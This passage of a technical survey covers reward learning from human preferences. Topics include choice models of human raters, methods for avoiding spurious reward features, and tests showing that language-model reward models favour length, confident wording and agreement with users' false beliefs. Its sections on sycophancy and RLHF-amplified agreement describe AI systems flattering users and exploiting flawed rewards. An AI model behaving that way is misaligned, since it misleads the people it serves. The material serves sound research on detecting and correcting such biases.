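The single ranked example in Seaquest helped more than extra caution could have, and several methods try to find such examples automatically. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small gridworld tasks to test these methods. In three, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the agent usually walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success, and a reward network may learn to reward standing still anywhere. In the other three, the goal has a particular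 position or colour in 90% of training environments but not in the test.

If 10% of trajectories break the usual pattern, a random pair has only a 19% chance of including at least one. IMPEC therefore chooses which trajectories to ask about. It uses a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its own weights, to find the trajectory whose place in a ranking would give the most information about the reward. The person's answers then determine where this trajectory belongs in the ranking. If 64 trajectories are already ranked, about six questions are enough to establish how the new one compares with all of them.

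IMPEC had the highest average score in five of the six tasks, and every method did badly in the sixth. In one task with lava, it scored 17.7, compared with 8.7 for standard training and 13.3 for a method that chose each pair separately by how informative it was. Choosing pairs separately was often no better than standard training, so picking informative pairs wasn't enough on its own. IMPEC scored higher mainly because the network learned the wrong goal in fewer runs.

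Chen and colleagues ran each method only five times and describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. Sorting also amplifies mistakes, because one wrong answer can put a trajectory in the wrong half of the ranking and produce dozens of false comparisons, though the simulated answers contained little noise. The method chooses from existing trajectories, so it can't distinguish two features that always vary together in the data.

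*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person could also say why they prefer one option. In the case of the large red box and the small blue one, the person might add "because it picks up the large box". A fixed language model turns this reason into a vector, and a trainable network turns each trajectory into another vector. The method splits each trajectory's vector into a part along the reason's vector and a part at right angles to it. Training makes the first part account for the preference and, in the stricter version, makes the second part contribute equally to the scores of both trajectories.

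The learned rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of other methods when the test changed which features went together, and policies did up to twice as well on new tasks. Hwang and colleagues kept the Bradley–Terry model and a point estimate, so the gain came from richer feedback. The words still leave some ambiguity, because if large boxes were red in every example, the network could learn to place red things in the direction of "large".

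Explicit models can use similar information to choose which questions to ask. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with a robot that has learned from demonstrations in which the person neglected a feature of the task. For example, someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might keep the cup upright but forget to keep it away from people. The posterior can then strongly favor a wrong estimate of how much the neglected feature matters, and ordinary active learning wastes its first questions correcting that estimate.

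The method divides the features into three groups before choosing any questions. It keeps what the demonstrations revealed about well-demonstrated features, discards what they seemed to reveal about neglected ones, and sets the weights of irrelevant ones close to zero. It uses variation in the demonstrations to detect neglected features, and a language model to classify features as irrelevant to the task. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so the most informative question is usually one in which those features differ.

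In simulations of a robot arm carrying objects past people, a stove and a laptop, this method improved the reward by 13.0% over standard active learning after five questions. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in one configuration. Setting the irrelevant weights close to zero gave only part of the benefit by itself, which suggests that discarding misleading evidence about the neglected features also mattered. When the method wrongly classified a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discarded good evidence and started from a worse reward.

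All the methods in this comparison used posteriors and linear rewards, so the results mainly test the prior and the choice of questions. They also show that a system can choose the wrong questions if its posterior is computed as though all the feedback were equally reliable.

The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about. In a study with 12 people, the revised prior and these explanations each significantly improved the learned reward after ten questions, and combining them improved it further. The explanations made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload participants reported. However, the experimenters told participants what the robot should optimize for and gave the method a correct list of neglected features.

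Directing people's attention to one feature means their answers don't show how to weigh it against the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit of explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but they haven't tested when to do this or whether changing the instructions would confuse people.

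## Studies of how real people choose, demonstrate and correct

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated people. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, point out that even the faulty teachers in *B-Pref* have no basis in human data or in the literature on cognitive biases. They argue for models that distinguish between people, such as experts and novices, take account of the setting, and change as a person learns or tires. They concede that this would make learning harder, which is the main reason researchers use simple models. Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on how badly Boltzmann rationality describes real people, which a few studies have measured.

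### Consistent mistakes

A person's mistakes are often related to one another, but Boltzmann rationality treats them as independent. The ten Lunar Lander players in Hong and colleagues' study, for example, tended to misjudge gravity in the same way. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. If the reward is already known, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because its prediction doesn't depend on the commuter's past choices.

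Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative applies the same exponential formula to whole policies:

$$P(\pi) \propto \exp(\beta \, J(\pi))$$

Here J(π) is policy π's average total reward. A policy covers every situation, so each action the person takes is evidence about what they will do later. If the person has taken route A for four days, the model predicts route A again. There are too many policies to list, so a neural network generates them from random numbers, and training brings their distribution close to the one in the formula. This training needs no human data if the reward is known.

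One study tested a new model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. At each moment of a three-minute game, the model predicted a player's next action from everything the player had done so far. In all three kitchens tested, standard Boltzmann rationality predicted no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as a network trained to imitate other people's games.

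The comparison with random guessing makes the Boltzmann model look worse than it is. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing. When Laidlaw and Dragan left these out, the Boltzmann model did better, though it still came last of the three. They also set β to 10 instead of fitting it to the players. Because they tested prediction with a known reward, their claim that the new model would infer unknown rewards better is still a conjecture.

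Treating a habit as a series of fresh choices exaggerates the evidence. Suppose route A is either 2 points better than route B or 2 points worse, and β is 1. If a commuter chooses A once, the odds that A is better are 7.4 to 1. Four independent choices of A would raise the odds to about 3,000 to 1. But if the commuter chose once and then followed a habit, the odds should stay at 7.4 to 1.

### Options that are almost the same

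The Boltzmann formula also gives odd predictions when some of the options are nearly identical. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) considers a person walking around an obstacle. With one route on the left and an equally good one on the right, the formula gives each a probability of 50%. If there is a second route on the right that differs from the first by a step or two, the formula gives each route 33%. The predicted probability of going left falls by a third, although the person is still choosing between left and right.

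Their model, called LESS, divides each option's weight by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

$$P(\xi) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi, \xi')}$$

The similarity s between two trajectories ξ and ξ′ can be scaled so that it is 1 when their features are identical and close to 0 when they are very different. In the three-route example, the left route resembles only itself, so its sum is 1. If the two right-hand routes are identical, each has a sum of 2, which halves its weight, and the probability of going left returns to 50%. If their similarity is 0.8, each has a weight of 1/1.8, and the probability of going left is 47%.

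The near-copy also changes what a robot learns. Suppose β is 1 and one side is better than the other by 1 point, but the robot doesn't know which. The table shows how strongly one choice by the person suggests that the side they took is better.

| Model | Chance of going left if all routes are equal | Odds for left after seeing left | Odds for right after seeing one of the right-hand routes |
|---|---|---|---|
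| Boltzmann, two routes | 50% | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Boltzmann, with an identical copy on the right | 33% | 3.7 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 |
| LESS, with the same copy | 50% | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |

With a huge number of copies on the right, the Boltzmann odds after a left turn approach 7.4 to 1, and a right turn provides almost no evidence. A robot that considers every possible arm movement has the same kind of problem, because some regions contain many more similar movements than others. It learns too much from demonstrations in sparse regions and too little from those in crowded ones.

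Bobu and colleagues tested this on 80 people recruited online, excluding three who failed an attention check. Participants picked a route through a small grid. One group saw one good route on each side, and 47.5% of them went left. Another 37 people saw one good route on the left and three similar ones on the right. From the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. In fact, 41% did. This is good evidence against the Boltzmann prediction, but with 37 people the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, so it doesn't show that LESS is exactly right. People also favoured one of the three right-hand routes, which neither model predicted.

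The benefit for inference is less clear. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a mug through tasks such as keeping it away from a laptop. A computer can't consider every movement the arm could make, so it uses a random sample, and the researchers checked how much the posterior changed from one sample to another. With one demonstration of the laptop task and samples of up to 100 movements, LESS was more consistent than the Boltzmann model. With larger samples there was no difference, and when the researchers pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, LESS was less consistent. The true rewards were unknown, so the test couldn't measure accuracy.

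Reward networks trained on comparisons avoid this problem. The rater sees two options, so there is no crowd of near-copies in the denominator.

### Do people judge rewards or decisions?

Comparisons between short clips of behaviour have a different problem. The standard method, including Christiano and colleagues' version, assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. In chess, the reward is zero until the game ends, so this assumption implies that people would have no preference between a clip of a brilliant mid-game move and a clip of a mid-game blunder.

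Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. They call this shortfall the clip's regret. When actions have predictable effects, it is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[\text{sum of rewards} + V^*(\text{end})\right]$$

V* is the total reward still available from a state to someone who acts optimally. In one example, each step has a reward of −1 and a van starts five steps from its destination. It drives two steps towards the destination in the first clip and two steps away in the second. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, but the first has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Replacing summed reward with regret in the Bradley–Terry formula raises the chance of preferring the first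 clip from 50% to 98%.

The researchers taught online participants a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, in which reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. The participants then compared pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. A loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving people's answers a typical probability of 57%, and 0.62 to 54%. Regret was the better model, but neither predicted individual answers well. Some of the answers were ties, for which no model can have a loss below 0.69.

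With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model did. With about 180 or more, both models always led to one, but Knox and colleagues had collected some of the data specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without those data, the summed-reward model led to policies that were worse than random ones.

The two models also differ in what can be learned from unlimited data. If every clip has the same length, adding 2 to the reward for each step changes no comparison of summed rewards. But it turns a penalty of 1 per step into a gain of 1, so the best policy for a van with that reward would be never to arrive. Regret changes when the best policy changes, and Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based answers to every possible comparison identify the best policies. Using regret takes more computation, because the system has to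 work out the best behaviour under each reward it considers. In their experiments, they approximated this calculation and used rewards that were weighted sums of known features.

If people judge by regret but a network is trained as if they judged by summed reward, the network learns the optimal advantage function instead of the reward. This function scores the best action in each situation 0 and every other action below 0 by the amount it loses relative to the best one. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) investigates the consequences. In the environment where the raters made their judgements, the mistake can be harmless, since maximising this score still favours the best actions. But the score depends on that environment. If the bridge on the shortest route closes, a step towards the bridge still scores 0. A robot that had learned the real reward,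 with a penalty for each step and a bonus for arriving, could have planned a detour.

Another way to close the gap is to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this in the delivery game. They showed some participants the summed reward or regret of each clip, trained others to work it out, and gave others a reworded question. The reworded question asked either which path had better immediate outcomes, to encourage summed-reward answers, or which path reflected better decision-making, to encourage regret-based answers.

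| Change | Target model | People (treated, control) | Answers significantly closer to the target? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the figure | Summed reward | 39, 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Show the figure | Regret | 43, 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people | Summed reward | 10, 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Train people | Regret | 10, 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | Summed reward | 10, 10 | Yes | Yes |
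| Train people, then switch to a new game | Regret | 10, 10 | No | Yes |
| Reword the question | Summed reward | 9, 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9, 9 | No | Yes |

Showing the figure requires already knowing the reward, so only the other methods are practical. Working out regret in a new game seems to have tired people, who reported more trouble concentrating than those trained on summed reward. They also had less room to improve, because untrained people in the new game already fitted the regret model better than trained people fitted the summed-reward model. In a version of the game with random outcomes, one reworded question moved people towards the regret model, although the researchers had intended a different one.

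These results suggest that rewording the question can make a fixed formula fit people's answers better, without changing the learning algorithm. However, the groups were small, and the researchers had taught everyone the reward, so they could check the answers against it. If people were answering based on what they themselves wanted, it would be hard to tell whether training had made their answers clearer or just different.

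For chatbots, it usually makes little difference whether human feedback is modeled with regret or summed reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that language models are mostly trained as if each response were a single step, and in that case the regret and summed-reward models are largely the same. They expect the difference to matter when training covers longer tasks.

### People who are trying to teach

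People may also answer differently when they know a machine is learning from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which annotators sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach the system a norm. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) distinguish a literal person, who simply pursues the reward, from a pedagogic one, who acts to teach the machine what the reward is.

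In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person walks on it half the time, and a teacher always does, to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both stay on the pavement. A robot that starts with even odds and sees someone on the pavement lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one third if it assumes the person is literal, and to zero if it assumes the person is a teacher. If grass is allowed and a literal person happened to take the pavement, the robot that assumes a teacher becomes certain of something false. A robot that mistakes a teacher for a literal person is only less sure than it could have been.

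Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in any task where person and robot share a payoff. The proof takes three steps:

- A robot that correctly assumes a teacher does at least as well with a teacher as a robot that assumes a literal person.
- With a robot that assumes a literal person, a teacher does at least as well as a literal person, because improving on literal behaviour is what defines a teacher here.
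- With a literal person, a robot that correctly assumes this does at least as well as one that assumes a teacher.

Together, these steps put the robot that takes a teacher literally above the robot that takes a literal person for a teacher.

They then used data from an experiment in which 60 people crossed a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the person 2 points, so there were eight possible rewards. The experimenters paid one group only for their own points. They told the other group that a learner would see their demonstration, and paid them for the learner's points too. For the first group, assuming that people were literal worked better than assuming that they were teaching, as the theorem suggests. It also worked slightly better for the group that was teaching, although that difference wasn't significant.

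The theorem doesn't predict this last result, because it assumes a correct model of the teacher. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the teaching group, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the literal group. When only 70% of simulated people taught, the accuracy of the robot that assumed a teacher fell by ten percentage points to 90%, and the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. This drop explains only part of the real result, so people must also have departed from the teaching model in other ways.

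A mixture of the two models predicted the teaching group's behaviour much better, but a robot using it inferred the rewards no more accurately. Shah and colleagues' simulations had shown a similar mismatch between prediction and inference. Milli and Dragan use an example of nine cases, three with one reward and six with another, to prove that this can happen. The same action occurs in one of the three and two of the six. A model that matches these frequencies gives the action a probability of one third under either reward, so a robot that starts with even odds still has even odds after seeing the action. The correct odds are 2 to 1 in favour of the second reward. A worse model, which gives the action a probability of two thirds under the second reward, produces those odds because its error cancels the error in the robot's prior. The accurate model would produce them too if the prior reflected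 that the second reward was twice as common.

These findings suggest that taking raters' feedback literally, as standard reward-model training does, is a fairly safe default. They are less encouraging for methods that benefit from assuming that people are trying to teach, as some solutions of assistance games do.

### How strong a preference is

A single choice shows which option someone prefers but not how strongly, and the strength matters whenever outcomes are uncertain. Knox and colleagues describe a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning some amount. If people always pick the better outcome, they choose winning over abstaining and abstaining over losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11.

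Chan and colleagues showed that noisy choices can reveal the size of a preference, but this requires asking about the same pair repeatedly. Large datasets for language models usually contain only one choice per pair, so a network has to estimate those sizes by generalising from other pairs.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, add a second source of information, such as how quickly the person answered. A fast answer often indicates a strong preference, but some people are fast at everything, so the method compares answers only within a group, such as those from one annotator. It sorts the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest and trains the network to reproduce that order. If the network's score gaps for the stronger and weaker preference are $g_1$ and $g_2$, the probability of the correct order is

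$$\frac{e^{g_1}}{e^{g_1} + e^{g_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{g_2}}{e^{g_2} + 1}$$

The 1 in each denominator represents a gap of zero, so training pushes both gaps above zero. Gaps of 2 and 1 give the correct order a probability of 49%. Swapping them gives 22%, so training favours the larger gap for the stronger preference. The Bradley–Terry loss is the same either way. With only one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

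In simulations with noisy response times, the method needed 61–83% of the data to match standard training. On real data, the results depended on the signal. These data came from MultiPref, in which 227 crowdworkers compared language-model responses, with four judgements of each pair. Agreement among annotators raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points. Annotators' own statements that a preference was slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which wasn't significant. Response times worked poorly, perhaps because the workers also had to fill in ratings and reasons.

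Agreement is an imperfect measure of preference strength, since four people may all have the same mild preference. Measuring it also requires several judgements of each pair. Still, the improvement shows that a reward network can learn from a richer description of human choice while remaining a point estimate. Kaufmann and colleagues haven't yet shown that the improvement leads to better chatbots.

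### Feedback that no considered reward explains

Sometimes a person cares about something the system can't represent. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot whose reward can depend only on efficiency, the distance to the table and the distance to a laptop. If someone moves the robot's arm to keep a cup away from their body, no reward built from those three features explains the correction.

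They solve this by inferring β along with the reward. If the person's action looks nearly optimal under some reward, that reward and a high β explain it well. If it looks poor under every reward, the best explanation is a β close to zero, so the robot learns almost nothing from the action. Like Ghosal and colleagues, they keep the rewards at a fixed overall size, so that scaling them up can't compensate for a low β.

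A small example shows the effect. Suppose there are four ways to move the cup and two candidate rewards:

| Movement | Reward for staying near the table | Reward for avoiding the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Low over the table | 1 | 0 |
| Far from the laptop | 0 | 1 |
| Wide of the person's body | 0 | 0.5 |
| Straight across | 0 | 0 |

The person chooses the third movement. A robot with β fixed at 5 then assigns odds of 11 to 1 that the person wants it to avoid the laptop. A robot that starts by treating β = 0 and β = 5 as equally likely puts those odds at only 1.3 to 1, because it now assigns an 86% probability to β = 0.

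Bobu and colleagues show the same pattern with demonstrations on a robot arm. After a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the posterior probability was highest for the right reward and the highest β. After a real person's less precise demonstration, it was still highest for the right reward, but with a lower β. After a perfect demonstration of avoiding the person's body, the posterior was spread almost evenly over all the rewards at the lowest values of β.

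The robot can respond to a low β by asking for clarification or by ignoring the correction. Ignoring it prevents a false conclusion, but the robot then keeps doing what the person was trying to stop. A low β also doesn't show whether the person was careless or the robot lacks a feature. The method becomes less sensitive as the robot considers a wider range of possible rewards, because one of them will probably fit the feedback fairly well by chance. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this and say only much more feedback would then expose the problem. Their experiments used just a few features.

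A standard reward model fixes β at 1, so its only counterpart is a weak one, the size of its score gaps. If the network can't explain the raters' answers, its gaps on new comparisons should stay small and its loss should stay near 0.69. But these measures describe the data as a whole, and they don't reveal when a spurious feature predicts the answers, as in Tien and colleagues' robot tasks.

Detecting one strange answer is harder still, partly because of the form of the feedback. A demonstration is a choice among thousands of movements, so it can be very unlikely under every candidate reward. A comparison has only two possible answers, and a flexible network can nearly always fit a reward that favours the one the rater gave. With such a network, a poor fit shows up only when many answers conflict, for instance when raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

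## Tests of language-model reward models for misleading features

The learned reward is obviously wrong when a robot arm folds up and spins, as in Tien and colleagues' experiments, but a faulty reward that makes a chatbot's answers longer or more flattering can look like an improvement. High accuracy on ordinary test comparisons doesn't rule out a faulty reward, because a spurious feature usually predicts the preferences in those comparisons too. Researchers therefore look for misleading features in the reward models themselves.

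Reward models trained on preferences are one of several sources of reward in use in 2026. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two others. Rule-based verifiers check answers automatically, but only for tasks such as mathematics and coding. Generative reward models, which are language models that write a critique before giving a verdict, cover a much wider range of tasks, but 20–30% of their correct verdicts came with a flawed critique. Reward models that output a single score are also used outside reinforcement learning to pick the best of several responses, filter training data and search automatically for a chatbot's failures (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, *One Bias After Another*, 2026).

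### How to measure reliance on a feature

The simplest test measures the correlation between a feature and the reward model's score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), which studies five features of style, measures length by counting characters and the number of paragraphs by counting line breaks. But longer answers are often better, so even a perfect reward model's scores would correlate somewhat with length.

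In a controlled edit, researchers change one property of a response and compare the reward model's scores before and after. They usually have a language model do the rewriting, which may change other things, such as how smoothly the text reads. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) address this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by rewriting twice, first adding the feature and then removing it from the result. They compare the two rewritten versions, so that both carry traces of rewriting.

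Researchers can also alter a test set so that a feature no longer correlates with the preferred answer, then measure how much the reward model's accuracy falls.

These measures can disagree about the same reward model. On a broad benchmark, the scores of one leading model, Skywork-Llama-8B, correlated with length at 0.27. But when Fein and colleagues padded correct answers to maths questions, the same model gave them lower scores. Someone who looked only at the correlation would have corrected the maths scores in the wrong direction.

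A change in score isn't always a mistake, since people may prefer the edited version. *RewardExplainer* (2026) counts a feature as a potential bias only if the reward model disagrees with the human label on the original pair and edits in both directions confirm that the feature affects the score.

### Length and agreement in early reward models

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets in *A Long Way to Go*. WebGPT's labels came from human labellers, Stack's from upvotes on a question-and-answer site, and RLCD's from prompting a language model to write better and worse answers.

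| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing the data by length | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

The data favoured longer answers only slightly, with a 55.7% chance of winning, which corresponds to a score advantage of 0.23 in the Bradley–Terry model. An effect that small can still produce a correlation of 0.72 if the network has learned little else, which was apparently true of the WebGPT network. Once the data stopped favouring longer answers, its accuracy was barely better than guessing. Singhal and colleagues also tracked individual comparisons during training. The network made low-confidence predictions for most of them,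 and its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, followed length.

Reinforcement learning then raised reward partly by making responses longer. On WebGPT, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When Singhal and colleagues compared only responses of similar length, 2% of the increase in reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

They also replaced the learned reward with a formula that depended only on how close a response was to a target length. On WebGPT, language-model judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges may themselves favour long answers, so these results may reflect the evaluation as much as the reward.

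Balancing the data worked best on Stack. The policy trained on the balanced reward wrote shorter answers than the starting model, and the judges preferred them to the standard policy's answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, most of the correlation remained after balancing, so removing an imbalance in the data does not always remove the bias.

The classic study of sycophancy is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). Sycophancy means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a false belief. The study used 266 misconceptions to test the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2. The reward model gave a persuasive answer that agreed with the user a higher score than a brief correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than agreement, but for the hardest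 misconceptions, the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time.

This was a severe test, because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts under a related reward model. With ordinary responses, picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. The reward model evidently gave higher scores for truth as well as agreement, and the result depended on which answers were available.

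Crowdworkers without internet access made similar mistakes. As the misconceptions got harder, they less reliably preferred corrections to responses that persuasively agreed with the misconception. Collecting more of the same feedback would therefore not have fully solved the problem.

### Newer reward models

Developers responded by curating their data, and the biases changed. Fein and colleagues tested four reward models from near the top of a public leaderboard and an older one based on the DeBERTa network. For each maths question they prepared a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer that was nearly three times as long. The older model scored padded answers higher than concise ones. Several newer models scored them lower, sometimes even below concise wrong answers. People may well dislike padding, but few would want brevity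 to matter more than correctness.

All five models also penalised hedging. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. They scored wrong answers higher when they were stated flatly. Training a chatbot on such scores rewards it for sounding certain whether or not it is right.

To test for agreement, Fein and colleagues added the user's own suggestion to questions that the reward model could answer correctly without it.

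| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The ideal figures are 0% and 100%. The best model still repeated the user's mistake on about a quarter of the questions it could answer correctly.

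Some of these biases are easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues averaged the network's internal features over padded answers and over concise ones, called the difference a "length direction", and removed that component from each response's features before scoring it. Since the last step of a reward network is a weighted sum of features, this resembles deleting one feature from an explicit model. For DeBERTa, it cut the correlation between score and length on the broad benchmark from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy over the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same method reduced the penalty for hedging.

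Every change that made a reward model agree less with users' wrong suggestions also made it agree less with right ones, or had other drawbacks. Agreeing with a user is often correct, and the models don't seem to represent unwarranted agreement as a separate feature that one could delete.

All these tests use readable text. On text far from the training data, scores can be unrelated to quality. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) shows that leading reward models can score meaningless text found by optimisation far above good answers, even though random text scores low.

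### Biases of the raters and biases of the network

If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a reward network that fits their choices perfectly will reproduce their bias and score longer answers higher. If the raters don't care about length and the network still scores longer answers higher, the network has added the bias. To tell these cases apart, researchers need both human judgements and network scores for the same answers, edited to change only their length.

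Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 edited pairs. On average, having more of a feature had a weak negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a positive correlation with the choices of a strong reward model (+0.36).

The results behind the average differ widely between features. The preference for lists came mainly from the raters. In the training data, when only one of two responses used a list, raters had chosen that response 65.5% of the time, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about one in seven edited pairs. The preference for jargon looks more like a bias of the reward models. Raters had chosen the response with jargon 54.4% of the time, but the reward models went against the human majority on more than half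 of the edited pairs.

Reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but their choices differed from people's on about 40% of individual pairs. A reward model can therefore match the overall rate of a human preference without having learned when people hold it.

These figures are limited because the people who judged the edits had not labelled the training data, and because the edits were exaggerated. One flattering answer, for example, praised the user's "insightful question" about exercise. The reward models' training data may have included few responses like that.

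Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked directly for bias in the raters. They argue that agreement is sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction, so they had a language model judge how valid each claim was and how far each response agreed with it. They applied this method to three datasets. Crowdworkers labelled HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues also analysed. Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of a public website that compares chatbots. Community Alignment has annotators from five countries and aims to capture diverse values.

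| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Difference, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Difference, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

When two answers differed in agreement, people in the first two datasets usually chose the more agreeable one, but the effect was modest and often strongest where agreeing was right. This weakens the simple explanation that reward models learn to favor flattery because people like it. The data can still mislead a reward model, though. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the labels in a dataset full of valid claims can favor agreement for good reasons and still teach a network that agreement is good in general. Agreement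 is then a spurious feature even though every label is sensible. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims, however, does seem to reflect a real bias among the voters.

Even a modest bias in a reward model's scores can have a large effect after training, because the KL-penalised policy weights responses by exp(score/τ). In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that this training increases agreement with a false belief exactly when responses that agree with the belief have a higher average weight than responses that correct it.

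For example, suppose raters prefer agreement to correction 62% of the time, which gives agreement a score advantage of 0.5. If the starting model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, training with τ = 1 raises this to 41%, and training with τ = 0.1 raises it to 98%. If the starting model almost never agrees with false claims, agreement remains rare after moderate training. In the experiments, score gaps in favour of agreement were common, and the gaps predicted which way behaviour would shift.

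*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) investigates another possible source, the language model that the reward network starts from. Fein and colleagues' table is consistent with this. The three Skywork models share a training procedure but start from different language models, and their rates of agreement with wrong suggestions range from 24% to 43%. They also differ in size, so the starting models' values may not fully explain the range.

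Explicit observation models can correct for a bias that comes from the raters, but not for one that comes from the network. If raters are biased toward length, a researcher can write a likelihood with one term for quality and another for length, fit both, and discard the length term when computing the reward. This works only if the likelihood includes that bias and someone has classified it as a bias rather than something the raters want. If the bias comes from the network, a better model of the raters won't remove it, so the remedy has to change the features or the data.

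### Training a network to ignore misleading features

Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither response had a given feature, rewrote the losing response to include it, and trained the network on the altered comparisons. Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the networks had not been rewarding these features more than people did, and the new data made them reward the features too little. Like an explicit model, the method needs a list of suspect features and a measurement of how much people like each one.

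*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes CausalRM, a method that needs no such list. A language model turns the prompt and response into a vector, and an encoder splits the vector's information into two parts. The reward depends only on the "causal" part. A second predictor uses the other part to predict people's preferences, and training adjusts the encoder to make those predictions fail. Two further terms limit how much information the causal part can hold and require the two parts together to reconstruct the original vector. The preference loss is still Bradley–Terry, and the final reward is a single score.

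On maths datasets unlike the training data, CausalRM's accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 83.0% for a standard reward model. On unfamiliar dialogue datasets, the accuracies were 62.3% and 59.7%. Policies trained with CausalRM also solved more maths problems than those trained with the standard model, with 74.0% against 67.8% on the familiar datasets.

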